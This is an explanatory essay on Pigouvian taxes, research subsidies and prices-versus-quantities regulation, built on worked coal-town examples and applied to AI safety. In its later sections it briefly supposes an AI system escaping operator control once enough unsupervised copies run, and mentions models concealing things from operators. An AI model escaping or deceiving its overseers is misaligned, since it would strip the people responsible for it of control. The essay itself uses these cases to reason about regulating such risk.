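# Taxes and research subsidies as remedies for unpriced harm and underfunded safety

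## Harms the market does not price and safety research it does not fund

Taxes on harmful activities and public money for research are the standard economic remedies for effects that people and companies leave out of their private decisions. The tax addresses cases where a factory, a driver or a software company hurts people who had no say in the matter and pays nothing for it. The public money supports research into making such activities safer, because a laboratory recovers only part of what it spent when others copy its findings. Economists developed the theory using the examples of coal smoke, straying cattle and industrial invention. The same arguments are now used in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), where the possible harms range from fake intimate images to human extinction.

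### Smoke, laundry and Pigou's tax

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not in its price. Coal smoke is the textbook case, and in 1918 an air pollution board in Manchester measured a small part of its cost. An investigator collected a hundred statements of weekly laundry costs from working-class homes in Manchester, a smoky town, and a hundred comparable ones from Harrogate, a clean one. The Manchester households spent an extra seven and a half old pence a week on fuel and washing materials. Over a city of three quarters of a million people, that came to more than £290,000 a year, not counting the labour of the washing. The factories paid none of this, so an owner deciding whether to burn another ton of coal weighed only the price of the coal against what the steam would earn.

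The British economist Arthur Pigou cited those figures in a note to *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, the book that gave the subject its standard form. He argued that people in business consider the private return on an investment and ignore its return to society. Where the two differ, self-interest puts too much money into some activities and too little into others. He wrote that the state can close the gap, most obviously through "bounties and taxes". The Pigouvian tax, named after him, equals the marginal damage, meaning the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others. An owner who faces such a tax burns an extra ton of coal only if it is worth more to him than the price of the coal plus the damage its smoke does to laundry. The government does not have to decide which chimneys should smoke less, because owners who can cut smoke cheaply will do so and the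 rest will pay the tax.

Pigou's own examples were modest: the special taxes that nearly every country put on alcohol, and a British petrol duty that paid for roads. He did not think a tax was always enough. He wanted town authorities to control building directly, and he thought commercial fraud should be banned outright.

### Coase's reply, and where bargaining breaks down

Forty years later, in *The Problem of Social Cost*, the economist Ronald Coase (1960) objected that this approach misdescribes the problem. He argued that harm is reciprocal because sparing the neighbours hurts the factory, so any rule chooses between two harms.

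His best-known example is a cattle-raiser whose steers stray onto a neighbour's crops. Adding a third steer to the herd destroys another $3 of crops a year. If the cattle-raiser is legally liable for the damage, he owes the farmer $3 for keeping that steer. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, and he gives up that money if he keeps it. The third steer costs him $3 in both cases, so he keeps it only if the meat is worth more than that plus his other costs. The liability rule therefore affects who ends up richer but not the size of the herd.

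Bargaining can also lead to solutions that a compensation rule misses, because the victim is sometimes the one who can avoid the harm most cheaply. Suppose a field earns the farmer $2 a year after costs, while the cattle trample $3 of its crop. A farmer who receives full compensation keeps planting because he still earns his $2, although the field now costs more to work than the surviving crop is worth. Both men would gain if the cattle-raiser paid him between $2 and $3 to leave the field unplanted.

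All of this assumes that bargaining costs nothing, which Coase himself called very unrealistic. The parties have to find out whom to deal with, tell them the terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. Two neighbours can manage that, but a whole city affected by smoke cannot. Coase accepted that government regulation might improve matters in such cases, but he insisted that regulation has its own costs and that doing nothing is sometimes the cheapest course.

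Coase's list of steps is a good guide to which harms private bargaining will miss altogether. When there are many victims, each would rather let the neighbours pay for the deal, because the air gets cleaner for everyone. People who are not yet born cannot negotiate. When nobody can tell in advance who the victims will be, bargaining fails at the first step, which is to find them. A risk of mass death some decades from now has all of these features, so Coase's reply, though strong for disputes over cattle, offers little reassurance about it.

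### Why research falls short even when it harms nobody

Pigou listed scientific research, along with smoke prevention, among the investments that benefit society more than the investor, and he ranked research as the most important of them. Inventors often can neither patent an improvement nor keep it secret, so competition soon lowers prices and the public receives the gain.

Economists use the term knowledge spillover for the part of a discovery's value that goes to people who did not pay for it. The discovery's appropriability, *a*, is the share of its value that its maker can keep, from 0 to 1. A firm will fund a project that costs *C* and is worth *V* to society only if *aV* is greater than *C*. Projects whose value lies between *C* and *C/a* would be worth more to society than they cost, but no firm will pay for them. The smaller *a* is, the wider this range.

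Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) explains why the share is so often small. It treats research as the production of information, which is hard to sell. A buyer cannot judge what information is worth until he has seen it, and by then he has it for nothing. Using it in a product reveals at least part of it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Research is also risky, and insuring a laboratory against failure would weaken its incentive to succeed. A large company can insure itself by running many small projects, but Arrow thought this an imperfect solution.

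Patents are only a partial remedy. Arrow imagined an inventor who discovers, after elaborate tests, that some metal resists high heat. To be fully rewarded, he would have to collect payment from everyone who uses the metal for that property, from the next inventor, who tests chemically related metals because of the discovery, and from anyone who profits from that inventor's results. No patent office could trace all these benefits. A deeper problem is that once knowledge exists, another person can use it at almost no cost, so the best price for it is close to zero, but a patent earns money by keeping the price higher. The more of an idea's value the inventor captures, the fewer people use it. The funding shortfall is worst in basic research, whose results are used only in other research. Arrow concluded that the government, or some other body not governed by profit and loss, would have to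 finance some of this work.

Richard Nelson had made a similar case three years earlier in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959). He argued that basic research is worth more to society than to whoever pays for it, so private money alone buys too little. Nelson (2006) looked back on both papers in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* and stood by most of what he had written. In the abstract, he repeated that nobody can predict the range of inventions that basic research will make possible, and that its results therefore belong in the public domain. His one mistake was to assume that nobody could patent basic science. American courts later upheld patents on purified proteins and isolated genes, which some holders used to shut out competing researchers.

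Nelson also came to distrust the phrase "market failure". He pointed out that knowing firms do a job badly explains very little about how universities or public laboratories do it. The warning applies to any research subsidy, because a gap in private funding is no evidence that a particular public programme will fill it well. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of American government support for computing research, reviewed several serious theoretical objections to public funding but still held to the general presumption that markets alone invest too little in new knowledge.

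An openly published research result comes close to what economists call a public good, something that many people can use at once and nobody can easily be kept from using. Paul Samuelson formalised the idea mathematically in a 1954 paper. *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017), a short article on the history of the idea, quotes passages from that paper in which he asserted that no decentralised system of prices can determine the right amount of such a good. Each person gains by pretending to want it less than he does and leaving others to pay. The same temptation keeps the residents of a smoky city from jointly paying the factory to cut its smoke.

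### AI safety has both problems

A company that trains and sells an AI model collects the revenue, but much of the harm the model might do would fall on people who never bought it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, gives the example of a system that lets users create sexual images of real people without their consent. The people in the images suffer the psychological and social harm. According to the report, incentives to prevent harm are even weaker when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source.

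Safety research has the weakness that Arrow described. Suppose a developer spends heavily on a test that detects when a model is concealing something from its operators. If the developer publishes the test, rivals can use it without paying for it. If the developer keeps it secret, the rivals' models stay as dangerous as before, and the public bears that danger too. Secrecy is therefore worse here than for an ordinary invention, where it only makes a product more expensive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) likens AI safety research to basic science because its spillovers are large and it needs money up front. AI companies also share a reputation. Trout writes that an accident comparable to the 1979 reactor failure at Three Mile Island could devastate the whole industry, so each developer's caution also protects its competitors.

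Developers have some private reason to spend on safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that offer their customers a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency will pay more for a safer model. Competition among the agencies generally pushes their own safety spending above the level that would maximise the industry's joint profit. The supplier, though, may spend too little, because the fees it negotiates capture only part of the value its safety work has for everyone else.

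Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks. That limit matters because the mechanism depends on what customers will pay for. An agency will pay to avoid embarrassing itself, but it has no commercial reason to pay for a slightly lower chance that an AI model helps someone attack a distant city. The market should therefore fund the safety work that customers notice, and the shortfall should be largest where the victims have no part in the sale.

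### Why governments underinvest as well

Governments could in principle act for victims who cannot bargain. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture given that May by the economist and Australian politician Andrew Leigh, discusses why they may not. It treats the risk of extinction as depending on two stocks, dangerous capability and defensive capacity. For AI, dangerous capability includes more powerful and more autonomous models. Defensive capacity includes testing, monitoring, research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and institutions willing to slow a release. Building capability brings profit to firms and strategic advantage to states. The returns on defence spill over to rivals and later generations, so firms and states invest too little in it.

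Human survival is a global public good. A country that pays for stronger AI safeguards lowers the risk for every other country, so each government has reason to hope that another will pay. Governments also struggle to show voters that prevention worked, because success means that a disaster did not happen. Leigh's strongest evidence is that many rich countries still lacked enough protective equipment and testing capacity for COVID-19 in early 2020, despite earlier outbreaks of SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika. Extinction risk is also hard to estimate. Long records put the annual chance of a house fire at about 1 in 300, which lets a government plan its fire service, but no comparable records exist for extinction. A government that underestimates the risk will budget too little to reduce it.

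Future people have more at stake than anyone, but they cannot vote, buy insurance, sue for damages or pay the living to be careful. How much this matters depends on a disputed question in ethics, as Leigh acknowledges. On some views, extinction wrongs only the people alive at the time, because those who are never born lose nothing. Even on these views, countries still free-ride on each other and prevention still wins no votes, and Leigh cites calculations in which the living have enough reason to spend heavily on prevention for their own sake. A government that counts only the harm to its own present voters will set both its tax and its research budget too low, even if its economists make no mistakes.

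### Paying for research and paying for use

A research subsidy is public money that lowers the cost of research, through a grant, tax credit, prize or public laboratory. People often confuse it with a subsidy for using a clean or safe product. Pigou noted that mechanical stokers and hot-air blasts could already make factory chimneys practically smokeless, and that the public interest required factories to use them beyond the point where they paid for themselves. Public money that helps a factory install such a stoker is a subsidy for use, while public money that helps an engineer invent a better one is a research subsidy. Pigou's examples of state support include both kinds. Germany protected its farmers from foreign competition, which rewarded farming as such, while Britain's Development Act of 1909 provided grants for research in agricultural science.

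Subsidies for AI safety can fund research, such as a grant to invent a better test for dangerous behaviour, or use, such as a tax credit for every company that runs an existing test. A subsidy for use rewards companies for avoiding harm, so it is a rough substitute for a tax on the harm itself, but it does little to encourage the invention of new methods. A research subsidy produces new methods, but a company that pays nothing for the harm it does may not use them if they are expensive to apply.

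Both remedies require a government to know a great deal. A Pigouvian tax has to equal the damage from one more unit of an activity, and nobody has measured that damage for an advanced AI system the way the Manchester board measured laundry costs. Arrow's rule is to fund research until the next pound would do more good elsewhere, but he doubted that anyone could work this out in advance. A government must still decide which remedy to use, how much to tax or spend, and what information to rely on.

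## What a tax and a research subsidy each correct when everything is known

A government that knew the harm done by every ton of coal and the value of every discovery could set both the tax and the research subsidy at exactly the right level. No government knows that much, but even one that did would leave some failures uncorrected if it used only one of the two.

### The tax rule

A town's factories burn *q* tons of coal. The first ton is worth almost £100 to the owners after they have paid for it, and each further ton is worth £1 less, so the marginal benefit is 100 − *q*. Every ton does £40 of harm to other people in the town. With no policy, the owners burn 100 tons, because beyond that another ton is worth nothing to them. Their total benefit is £5,000, the harm is £4,000, and the surplus for the town as a whole is £1,000.

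Every ton after the sixtieth is worth less to the owners than the £40 of harm it does. If they stopped at 60 tons, they would gain £4,200 and do £2,400 of harm, for a surplus of £1,800. A tax of £40 a ton makes them stop there. In general, if *B(q)* is the private benefit and *D(q)* the harm, the surplus *B(q)* − *D(q)* is largest where the marginal benefit *B′(q)* equals the marginal damage *D′(q)*. Owners who pay a tax *t* stop where *B′(q)* = *t*, so the right tax is *t* = *D′(q)*. The tax payments do not reduce the surplus because they only move money from the owners to the treasury.

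Cropper and Oates (1992) derived the same rule in *Environmental Economics*, a survey of the field, for an economy with many polluters and many victims, where the marginal damage is the sum of the harm to everyone. The tax has to equal the marginal damage at the best level of activity, which may differ from the damage at the current level. In the town the two are equal because every ton does the same harm. If the marginal damage were instead two thirds of *q*, the amount burned, the best level would still be 60 tons and the right tax still £40. But an official who measured the damage at 100 tons would find about £67, and a tax that high would cut coal use to 33 tons.

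Cropper and Oates also require the tax to fall on the pollution itself rather than on a related input or output. A tax on coal works as long as every ton makes the same smoke. Once a factory can burn coal more cleanly, a flat tax of £40 a ton doesn't reward it for doing so. From here on, the example therefore uses a tax on smoke, set at £1 for every £1 of harm. The revenue should not go to the victims in proportion to their losses, because full compensation removes their reason to protect themselves, as it did for Coase's farmer.

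*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies Pigou's rule to AI and distinguishes a corrective tax from one that only raises revenue. A tax lower than the marginal harm leaves part of the harm unpriced, but it can still achieve much of the benefit. Half the correct charge, £20 a ton, would cut the town's coal use to 80 tons and raise the surplus to £1,600, which is three quarters of the possible gain.

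### The subsidy rule

Without a subsidy, a firm compares its share of a discovery's value, *aV*, with the cost *C*. If the state pays a share *s* of the cost, the firm compares *aV* with (1 − *s*)*C*. When *s* = 1 − *a*, the firm compares *aV* with *aC*, so it goes ahead exactly when the discovery is worth more to society than it costs. For example, a firm that can keep 30% of the value should pay 30% of the cost, and the state should pay the other 70%.

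*Environmental and technology policies for climate mitigation* (Fischer and Newell, 2008) derives this rule for research that a firm can do in any amount. In its model of electricity generation, renewable energy producers invest in research in a first stage to lower their costs in a second. They expand their research until the cost of the last unit, after the subsidy, equals the part of the resulting savings they can keep. A planner would expand it until the full cost of the last unit equalled the full savings from it. Producers do as much research as the planner would when the share of the cost covered by the subsidy is one minus appropriability, the share of the savings that producers can keep.

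This rule leaves out some of the ways research can affect other firms. A firm whose research succeeds takes sales from its rivals, so in theory firms could do too much research. Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2004), in *A Tale of Two Market Failures*, concluded from the empirical evidence that knowledge spillovers are the larger effect. New technology also moves production between firms that charge different mark-ups over their costs. According to *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (2026), that shift can make research either more or less valuable to society, so it does not by itself justify a subsidy. A government that can correct production directly should do so.

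### The tax and the research together

Suppose engineers could spend *F* to find a way of firing furnaces that halves the harm from each ton of coal, to £20. Suppose also, for now, that the new method costs nothing to use and that every factory uses it once it exists. The right charge then falls to £20 a ton, and the best level of coal use rises to 80 tons.

| Policy | Coal burned (tons) | Total harm | Surplus |
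|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | £4,000 | £1,000 |
| Tax alone | 60 | £2,400 | £1,800 |
| Research alone | 100 | £2,000 | £3,000 − *F* |
| Both | 80 | £1,600 | £3,200 − *F* |

Research alone beats the tax alone only if *F* is below £1,200. That threshold depends on the numbers chosen, and an invention that removed a tenth of the harm would do far worse. In calibrated models of climate policy, the tax usually does much better than research alone.

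Each remedy also makes the other less valuable here. The tax adds £800 to the surplus when there is no research, but only £200 once the new method is in use. The research is worth £2,000 in an untaxed town and £1,400 in a taxed one, where there is less smoke for it to clean up. A research project costing £1,700 would therefore be worth funding only if the government could not tax smoke.

Research alone leaves coal use too high. The owners still burn 100 tons because the remaining smoke costs them nothing. The last 20 tons bring them £200 and do £400 of harm, which accounts for the £200 difference between the last two rows of the table. Fischer and Newell describe the same problem in electricity generation. A subsidy for renewable-energy research gives households no reason to use less power and generators no reason to switch from coal to natural gas, which emits about half as much carbon dioxide.

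Cleaner equipment can even increase the activity if it is also cheaper to run. *The Law and Economics of Subsidies* (Driesen and Popp, 2025) cites a study of a Mexican programme that paid households to replace old appliances between 2009 and 2012. The study used electricity bills from more than 25 million homes. New refrigerators cut electricity use by about 8%, but new air conditioners raised it because families ran them more often in the hot months. The programme subsidised adoption rather than research, but a research subsidy that produced an air conditioner that was cheaper to run would create the same incentive to use it more. A tax on the emissions from generating electricity would weaken that incentive.

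### Ten factories and two instruments

So far we have assumed that the research gets done. To see who would pay for it, we can divide the industry into ten equal factories, any of which can copy the new method for free. A factory that burns *x* tons has a marginal benefit of 100 − 10*x*. Under the tax, a factory using the old method burns six tons, pays £240 and keeps £180. With the new method it burns eight tons, pays £160 and keeps £320, so the research is worth £140 to each factory.

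If the research costs £900, no factory will pay for it alone, although the ten together would gain £1,400. Seven of them could split the cost and still gain, but each would rather be one of the three that copy the result for free. A grant of £760 covers the difference between the cost of the research and the £140 that the method is worth to the factory doing it.

The general rule gives a slightly larger grant. One factory keeps a tenth of the total value, so *a* is 0.1 and the state should pay 90% of the cost, or £810. The smaller grant of £760 is enough only if officials know both the cost and the factory's gain in advance. With a 90% subsidy, the factory makes the right decision whatever the cost. It pays *F*/10 and gains £140, so it goes ahead whenever *F* is below £1,400. Even then, the state may have to choose a factory and sign a contract with it, because each factory does better if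 a neighbour takes the grant.

Without the tax, halving the smoke saves the factories nothing, so appropriability is zero, the subsidy share is one, and the state must pay the whole £900. It also has to raise that money through other taxes, and Driesen and Popp point out that any inefficiency those taxes cause belongs in the cost of the subsidy. With both policies in place, the tax on smoke raises £1,600, nearly twice what the 90% grant costs.

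A higher tax would not do both jobs properly. It would make the new method more valuable to a factory up to a point, but it would also shrink the activity on which the method saves money. Under any tax rate, the research is worth at most about £167 to one factory, far short of £900, and reaching that maximum takes a charge two thirds above the harm. A charge 14% above the harm would be enough to make a £150 project worthwhile to a factory, but the factories would then burn about 77 tons, when the best level is 80.

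The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen stated the general principle in the early 1950s. A government with several independent targets needs at least as many independent instruments, just as a system of equations needs enough unknowns. The town has two targets, the right amount of coal and the right amount of research, and a single tax rate can generally hit only one of them. The instruments still affect each other, because the tax raises the private value of the research. The right subsidy is therefore 90% with the tax and 100% without it.

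Jaffe and colleagues apply this reasoning to clean technology, which they call "doubly underprovided" by markets because pollution is free and others can copy inventions. Public money for technology therefore complements a price on pollution, and using it as a substitute can be expensive. Fischer and Newell add another market failure, since producers also learn from making and using renewable energy and some of those lessons reach their competitors. Their best policy combines a price on emissions, a research subsidy and a subsidy for renewable output. *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets* (2026) uses a different model and also finds that a subsidy alone cannot match the best policy, which in that model is a tax equal to marginal damage.

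Market power is a further distortion. A monopolist already produces too little in order to keep its price high, so a tax on its pollution might do more harm through lost output than good through cleaner air. For Cropper and Oates, the full solution is the usual tax plus a subsidy for the monopolist's output. Regulators rarely have the power to pay this subsidy, so the next best choice is a somewhat lower tax. The survey cites estimates by Oates and Diana Strassmann suggesting that the lost output usually matters much less than the reduction in pollution, so a regulator could reasonably ignore the problem.

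One instrument can sometimes correct more if the industry's structure changes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that compulsory insurance for AI developers might help pay for safety research, though it considers public grants essential. In the town, an insurer that covered smoke damage for all ten factories would save on claims from every factory if research reduced the damage, so it might fund research that no single factory would. It would have that incentive only if the factories were liable for the harm, and liability works like the tax.

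Even when a government knows everything about harm and research, a tax may fail to encourage research because of timing. Factory owners invest now in the hope of lower tax bills later, so they must be able to predict the later tax. *Climate Policy and Innovation in the Absence of Commitment* (2016) studied a government that waits for the results of research and then sets the best policy for that moment. If the dirty technology has a constant marginal cost, a tax set in this way induces no research, though a limit on quantity can. If the marginal cost rises steeply enough, both can induce research, and the tax does so in more cases. Jaffe and colleagues see this as a practical reason to rely partly on research funding, since a government can spend money on research today but cannot bind its successors to a future tax.

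### When using the new method costs money

Now suppose that the cleaner method costs £1 for every ton burned. Each pound spent on it would prevent £20 of harm to the town, but an untaxed factory would gain nothing by paying, so no factory adopts the method. The state has spent £900 without reducing the smoke, and the surplus falls from £1,000 to £100.

With the tax on smoke, a factory that spends £1 on the method saves £20 in tax, so all ten adopt it. They burn 79 tons and the surplus is about £3,120 − *F*. When the method was free to use, the research was worth more without the tax. Now that it has a small running cost, the research is worth nothing without the tax and about £1,320 with it.

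*R&D Subsidies and Climate Policy* (Popp, 2004) describes the same problem in climate policy. A later review, *Innovation and Climate Policy* (Popp, 2010), cites a theoretical model by Carolyn Fischer in which public support for research on controlling emissions works only if at least a moderate environmental policy encourages firms to adopt the results. Some inventions need less help. Drivers have a private reason to buy a more efficient engine because it saves fuel, but equipment that only captures carbon dioxide saves its owner nothing while emissions are free.

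The state could also get the method into use without a tax. If it paid the £1 a ton, the factories would adopt the method and burn 100 tons, and the surplus would be £2,900 − *F*. If the law required the factories to use the method at their own expense, they would burn 99 tons and the surplus would be about £2,920 − *F*. Either policy would secure most of the value of the research, but both would leave coal use close to its old level and require officials to know which method to support. A charge on smoke would also reward a factory that found a better method or burned less coal.

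Taxes also leave some adoption problems unsolved. Jaffe and colleagues note that early users of a technology show others whether it works but are not paid for this. Nikula (2020), in *Instrument choice in the case of multiple externalities*, modelled a polluting industry in which green technology becomes easier to apply as more firms adopt it. The best policy in that model combines a uniform emissions price with a subsidy for early users. Poor information is another barrier, even to methods that appear to save money. The US Department of Energy sends university engineers to do free energy audits at small and medium-sized companies. Jaffe and colleagues report that the companies adopt only about half of the recommended projects, which suggests that information is not the only obstacle.

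AI developers face adoption costs too. Even if a published test for dangerous behaviour is free to copy, running it takes time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor.

### Paying factories to pollute less

If taxes are unpopular, a government might pay polluters to cut their emissions. In *Taxes versus subsidies*, Baumol and Oates (1988) compared an industry that requests such payments to a robber who asks his victims to pay him to go straight. They accepted that the polluter sometimes has the fairer claim, as when a company builds its factories far from town and people later move in around them. But they mainly asked whether subsidies can produce the same result as taxes.

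If the number of factories is fixed, a subsidy for burning less can have the same effect as a tax. Suppose the state pays each factory £40 for every ton by which it stays below its old level of ten tons. Burning another ton now means giving up £40, so the factory cuts back to six tons, as it would under the tax.

The tax and the subsidy differ in their effect on profits. Suppose each ton of coal makes goods that sell for £100, and a factory costs £500 to set up. With no policy, a factory earns £500 before set-up costs, so it just breaks even and nobody has a reason to build another. It would earn £180 under the tax and £580 under the subsidy. If new factories can claim the subsidy too, investors will build them until competition has removed the extra profit. In this example, that happens when the price has fallen to about £85 and each factory burns only about four and a half tons. Customers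 buy more at £85 than at £100, so the industry as a whole burns more coal than it would without the subsidy.

In *When subsidies for pollution abatement increase total emissions*, Kohn credits Baumol and Oates with first recognising that a subsidy can reduce each firm's emissions while raising the industry's total. He adds that the price must end up lower than before, because if it were higher, some firms could refuse the subsidy, produce at full scale and make a profit.

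A subsidy can raise total emissions, but it does not always do so. Kohn describes simulations by Stuart Mestelman in which total emissions fell. In some of them, firms polluted less per unit of output as they shrank, and in others new firms drove up the cost of scarce managers. Kohn's own model adds equipment that cleans up emissions, which can also lower the total. Mestelman argued that a subsidy may still be the best available choice where a tax is politically impossible.

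A subsidy can also be designed to give new firms no incentive to enter the industry. Cropper and Oates cite a scheme by Gene Mumy that taxes emissions above a baseline and pays for reductions below it. Only existing firms have a right to the payments. They can sell that right, or keep collecting after they close, so staying in the industry earns them nothing extra. A new firm has a baseline of zero and pays tax on everything it emits.

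A research grant does less to attract new factories than a payment for each ton avoided, because the state pays for a discovery once, however many factories use it. But the grant still does not make the industry the right size. Cropper and Oates explain that this happens only if firms bear the total cost of their emissions as well as the cost of the last unit. After the research, an untaxed factory burning ten tons does £200 of harm, which an investor deciding whether to build another one does not count.

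## What a regulator must know to set the right tax

The £40 tax in the coal town worked because the government knew how much each ton was worth to the factory owners and how much harm it did. Real regulators have to estimate both, and they may misjudge what it costs a company to be careful or how much harm its product does. An AI developer may also sincerely disagree with them about the harm. A tax on past harm also fails if the company cannot pay it.

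### A charge or a limit

A government can limit pollution directly instead of taxing it. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman compared the two. If the government knows everything, the choice makes no difference, because a tax of £40 a ton and a limit of 60 tons lead to the same coal use. Many economists preferred taxes, partly because they believed a price takes less information to set, but Weitzman argued that finding the right price takes exactly the same information as finding the right quantity. He also pointed out that companies almost never run their own divisions through internal prices.

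The two policies differ when the regulator is unsure of the factories' costs and cannot keep revising its decision. A limit fixes the amount of pollution but leaves the cost of meeting it uncertain. A tax fixes the price of polluting but leaves the amount uncertain, because factories clean up less when cleaning turns out to be expensive. Weitzman's formula for the difference is

Δ = *s*²(*B″* + *C″*) / (2*C″*²)

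His notation differs from that used so far. He treats clean air as the product, so *q* is now the number of tons of smoke that factories remove, *C* is their cost of removing it, and *B* is the benefit to everyone else. Δ is the expected surplus under the best charge minus the expected surplus under the best limit, so a positive Δ favours the charge. The regulator's uncertainty about costs is *s*², the variance of the gap between the true marginal cost and its estimate. *C″* is the slope of the marginal cost, or how much more each ton costs to remove than the one before. *B″* is the slope of the marginal benefit, which is negative because each ton removed does less good than the one before.

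Suppose *s*² is 4 and *C″* is 2. The regulator expects that at ten tons, removing slightly more would cost £20 a ton and bring £20 a ton in benefits. It either orders the factories to remove ten tons or charges them £20 for every ton they leave in the air. Costs then turn out to be £2 a ton higher or £2 a ton lower than expected, with equal probability. The factories remove ten tons either way under the order, but under the charge they remove nine if costs are high and eleven if costs are low. Whether this flexibility helps depends on the benefit of removing the tenth and eleventh tons.

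| *B″* | Tenth ton when costs are high | Eleventh ton when costs are low | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Benefit £20.50, cost £21 | Benefit £19.50, cost £19 | +£0.50 |
| −10 | Benefit £25, cost £21 | Benefit £15, cost £19 | −£4 |

When *B″* is −1, the factories are right to skip the tenth ton when it is expensive to remove and to remove an eleventh when it is cheap, so the charge is better than the limit by £0.50. When *B″* is −10, the charge leads them to save £21 by skipping a ton worth £25, or to spend £19 removing a ton worth £15, so the limit is better by £4. In both cases the charge saves £1 on average by letting factories respond to their own costs, but the varying amount of smoke costs the public £0.50 when *B″* is −1 and £5 when it is −10.

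A charge is better when the marginal cost curve is steeper than the marginal benefit curve, and a limit is better when it is flatter. Greater uncertainty about costs increases the advantage of the better policy but does not change which one is better. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, extended this rule to several jurisdictions that pollute one another and choose their policies strategically. Each should still compare its own two slopes if the uncertainties in different places are independent.

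### Catastrophic thresholds

A threshold beyond which catastrophe follows resembles the case where *B″* is −10. One of Weitzman's examples is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering airlines a price for each flight would attract the cheapest planes, but it might bring too few, which would be disastrous, or more than the rescue could use. It is better to order the right number, even if some of them cost more than necessary.

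Suppose an AI system could escape its operators' control once a certain number of copies were running unsupervised. Preventing one more unsupervised copy would be worth little when the total was far below that threshold, but a great deal when it was just short of it. A regulator using a tax would have to predict how many copies developers would pay to run, and if it misjudged their costs even slightly, the total could pass the threshold. Weitzman thought that, in general, prices could be a disastrous choice far more often than limits could.

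This argument for a limit is strong only if the regulator has a fairly good idea of where the threshold lies. Suppose that crossing the threshold costs £1,000 and that the regulator thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 units of activity. Each unit in that range then adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster, or £10 of expected harm. Expected marginal harm is therefore constant, which favours a charge.

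The formula does not include the size of the regulator's error about the harm. Factories respond to their own costs, so a mistaken estimate of the benefit of clean air does equal damage under a charge and a limit. This is discouraging for AI, because the harm is the largest unknown and choosing between the two policies does nothing to reduce that uncertainty. Weitzman made an exception for cases where costs and benefits rise together. If clean-up is most expensive when it does the most good, a charge lets factories do less of it at the worst time, so a limit becomes more attractive. AI may be such a case, since an unusually capable system would be both expensive for its developer to hold back and more dangerous to release.

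Charges have another advantage when many polluters have different cleanup costs, because those that can clean up cheaply do most of the cleanup. Weitzman showed that this advantage shrinks as the polluters' costs become more alike. It is probably small for the most advanced AI systems, because only a handful of companies build them and their methods are similar.

A regulator can also combine the two. *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (1997), a study of climate policy, considered a strict limit that the government relaxes once the permit price reaches a high trigger. With a limit at 1990 emissions and a trigger of $100 per ton of carbon, the combination did much better than the limit alone. The combination suits damage that builds up gradually. But near a catastrophic threshold, it would relax the limit when companies most wanted to exceed it.

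### Choosing a target and adjusting the tax

Weitzman assumes that the regulator has at least a rough estimate of the harm. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, thought that regulators usually can't be expected to have even that. Pollution affects many people, and damage to health or scenery has no obvious price. The correct tax also depends on the damage at the best level of activity, and nobody has yet observed that level.

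A regulator who looks for the right tax by measuring today's damage, taxing it and measuring again can overshoot repeatedly. In the coal town, if the marginal damage is two thirds of the number of tons burned, coal use would fall from 100 tons to 33, rise to 78, fall to 48 and rise to 68, slowly approaching the best level of 60. If each extra ton raised the marginal damage by more than it lowered the owners' marginal benefit, the swings would grow instead. Baumol and Oates warned that such a process might never settle and doubted that any government could keep repeating the measurements.

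Under one proposal, the government first chooses a target, such as halving the sulphur dioxide in a city's air, then taxes emissions and raises the rate until the air meets the target. Officials need to measure only the pollution, not the value of the damage or each factory's costs.

Even if the regulator chooses the wrong target, a tax reaches it at the lowest possible cost. Suppose two factories emit 22 tons each, and the city wants to halve the total of 44. The marginal cost of cutting emissions rises by £1 with each ton cut at the first factory and by £10 at the second. If the city orders each factory to cut 11 tons, the total cost is about £666. A tax of £20 a ton leads the first factory to cut 20 tons and the second to cut two, for a total cost of £220. Both factories stop where the next ton would cost £20 to cut, so shifting cuts from one to the other could not save money. Baumol and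 Oates cite a calculation for one polluted waterway in which uniform charges would have cost about half as much as direct controls.

They recommended the method only where pollution clearly does serious harm and is not very expensive to reduce. Almost any substantial cut is an improvement there, and they called rejecting a cut because it might not be exactly the right size "perverse perfectionism". If a target proves cheap to reach, the government can tighten it. Factories need some warning that the rate may change, so that they can design their equipment accordingly.

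Adjusting the tax by trial and error could work for AI harms that officials can count, such as fraud committed with cloned voices. For catastrophic risk, regulators have no measurement comparable to an air monitor's reading. They could target a substitute, such as a maximum rate of dangerous behaviour in standard tests, but developers would then have reason to improve their scores by whatever means were cheapest. Trial and error also works only if the first error is survivable. A government that underestimates a catastrophic risk may not get a second attempt, whereas a city that sets its sulphur tax too low can raise it after another winter of bad air.

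### When the developer expects less harm than the regulator

Developers can sometimes learn about a system's harm before it becomes widespread by giving the system to a few people first. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, modelled a regulator that can use such tests but disagrees with the developer about the risk. In their model, a single developer sells licences to identical households over two periods. In the first period, it can sell to everyone, test on a limited group, or sell to nobody. A larger test is more likely to produce information. In the second period, the developer sees any result and either releases the system to everyone or withdraws it.

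Every licence harms all households, including those that did not buy one. The developer expects less harm than society does, and neither changes its mind merely because the other disagrees. If the developer suffers some of the harm, it may choose to run a test even without regulation. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks. But an unregulated developer ignores the harm to everyone else, so it releases systems that society would rather withdraw.

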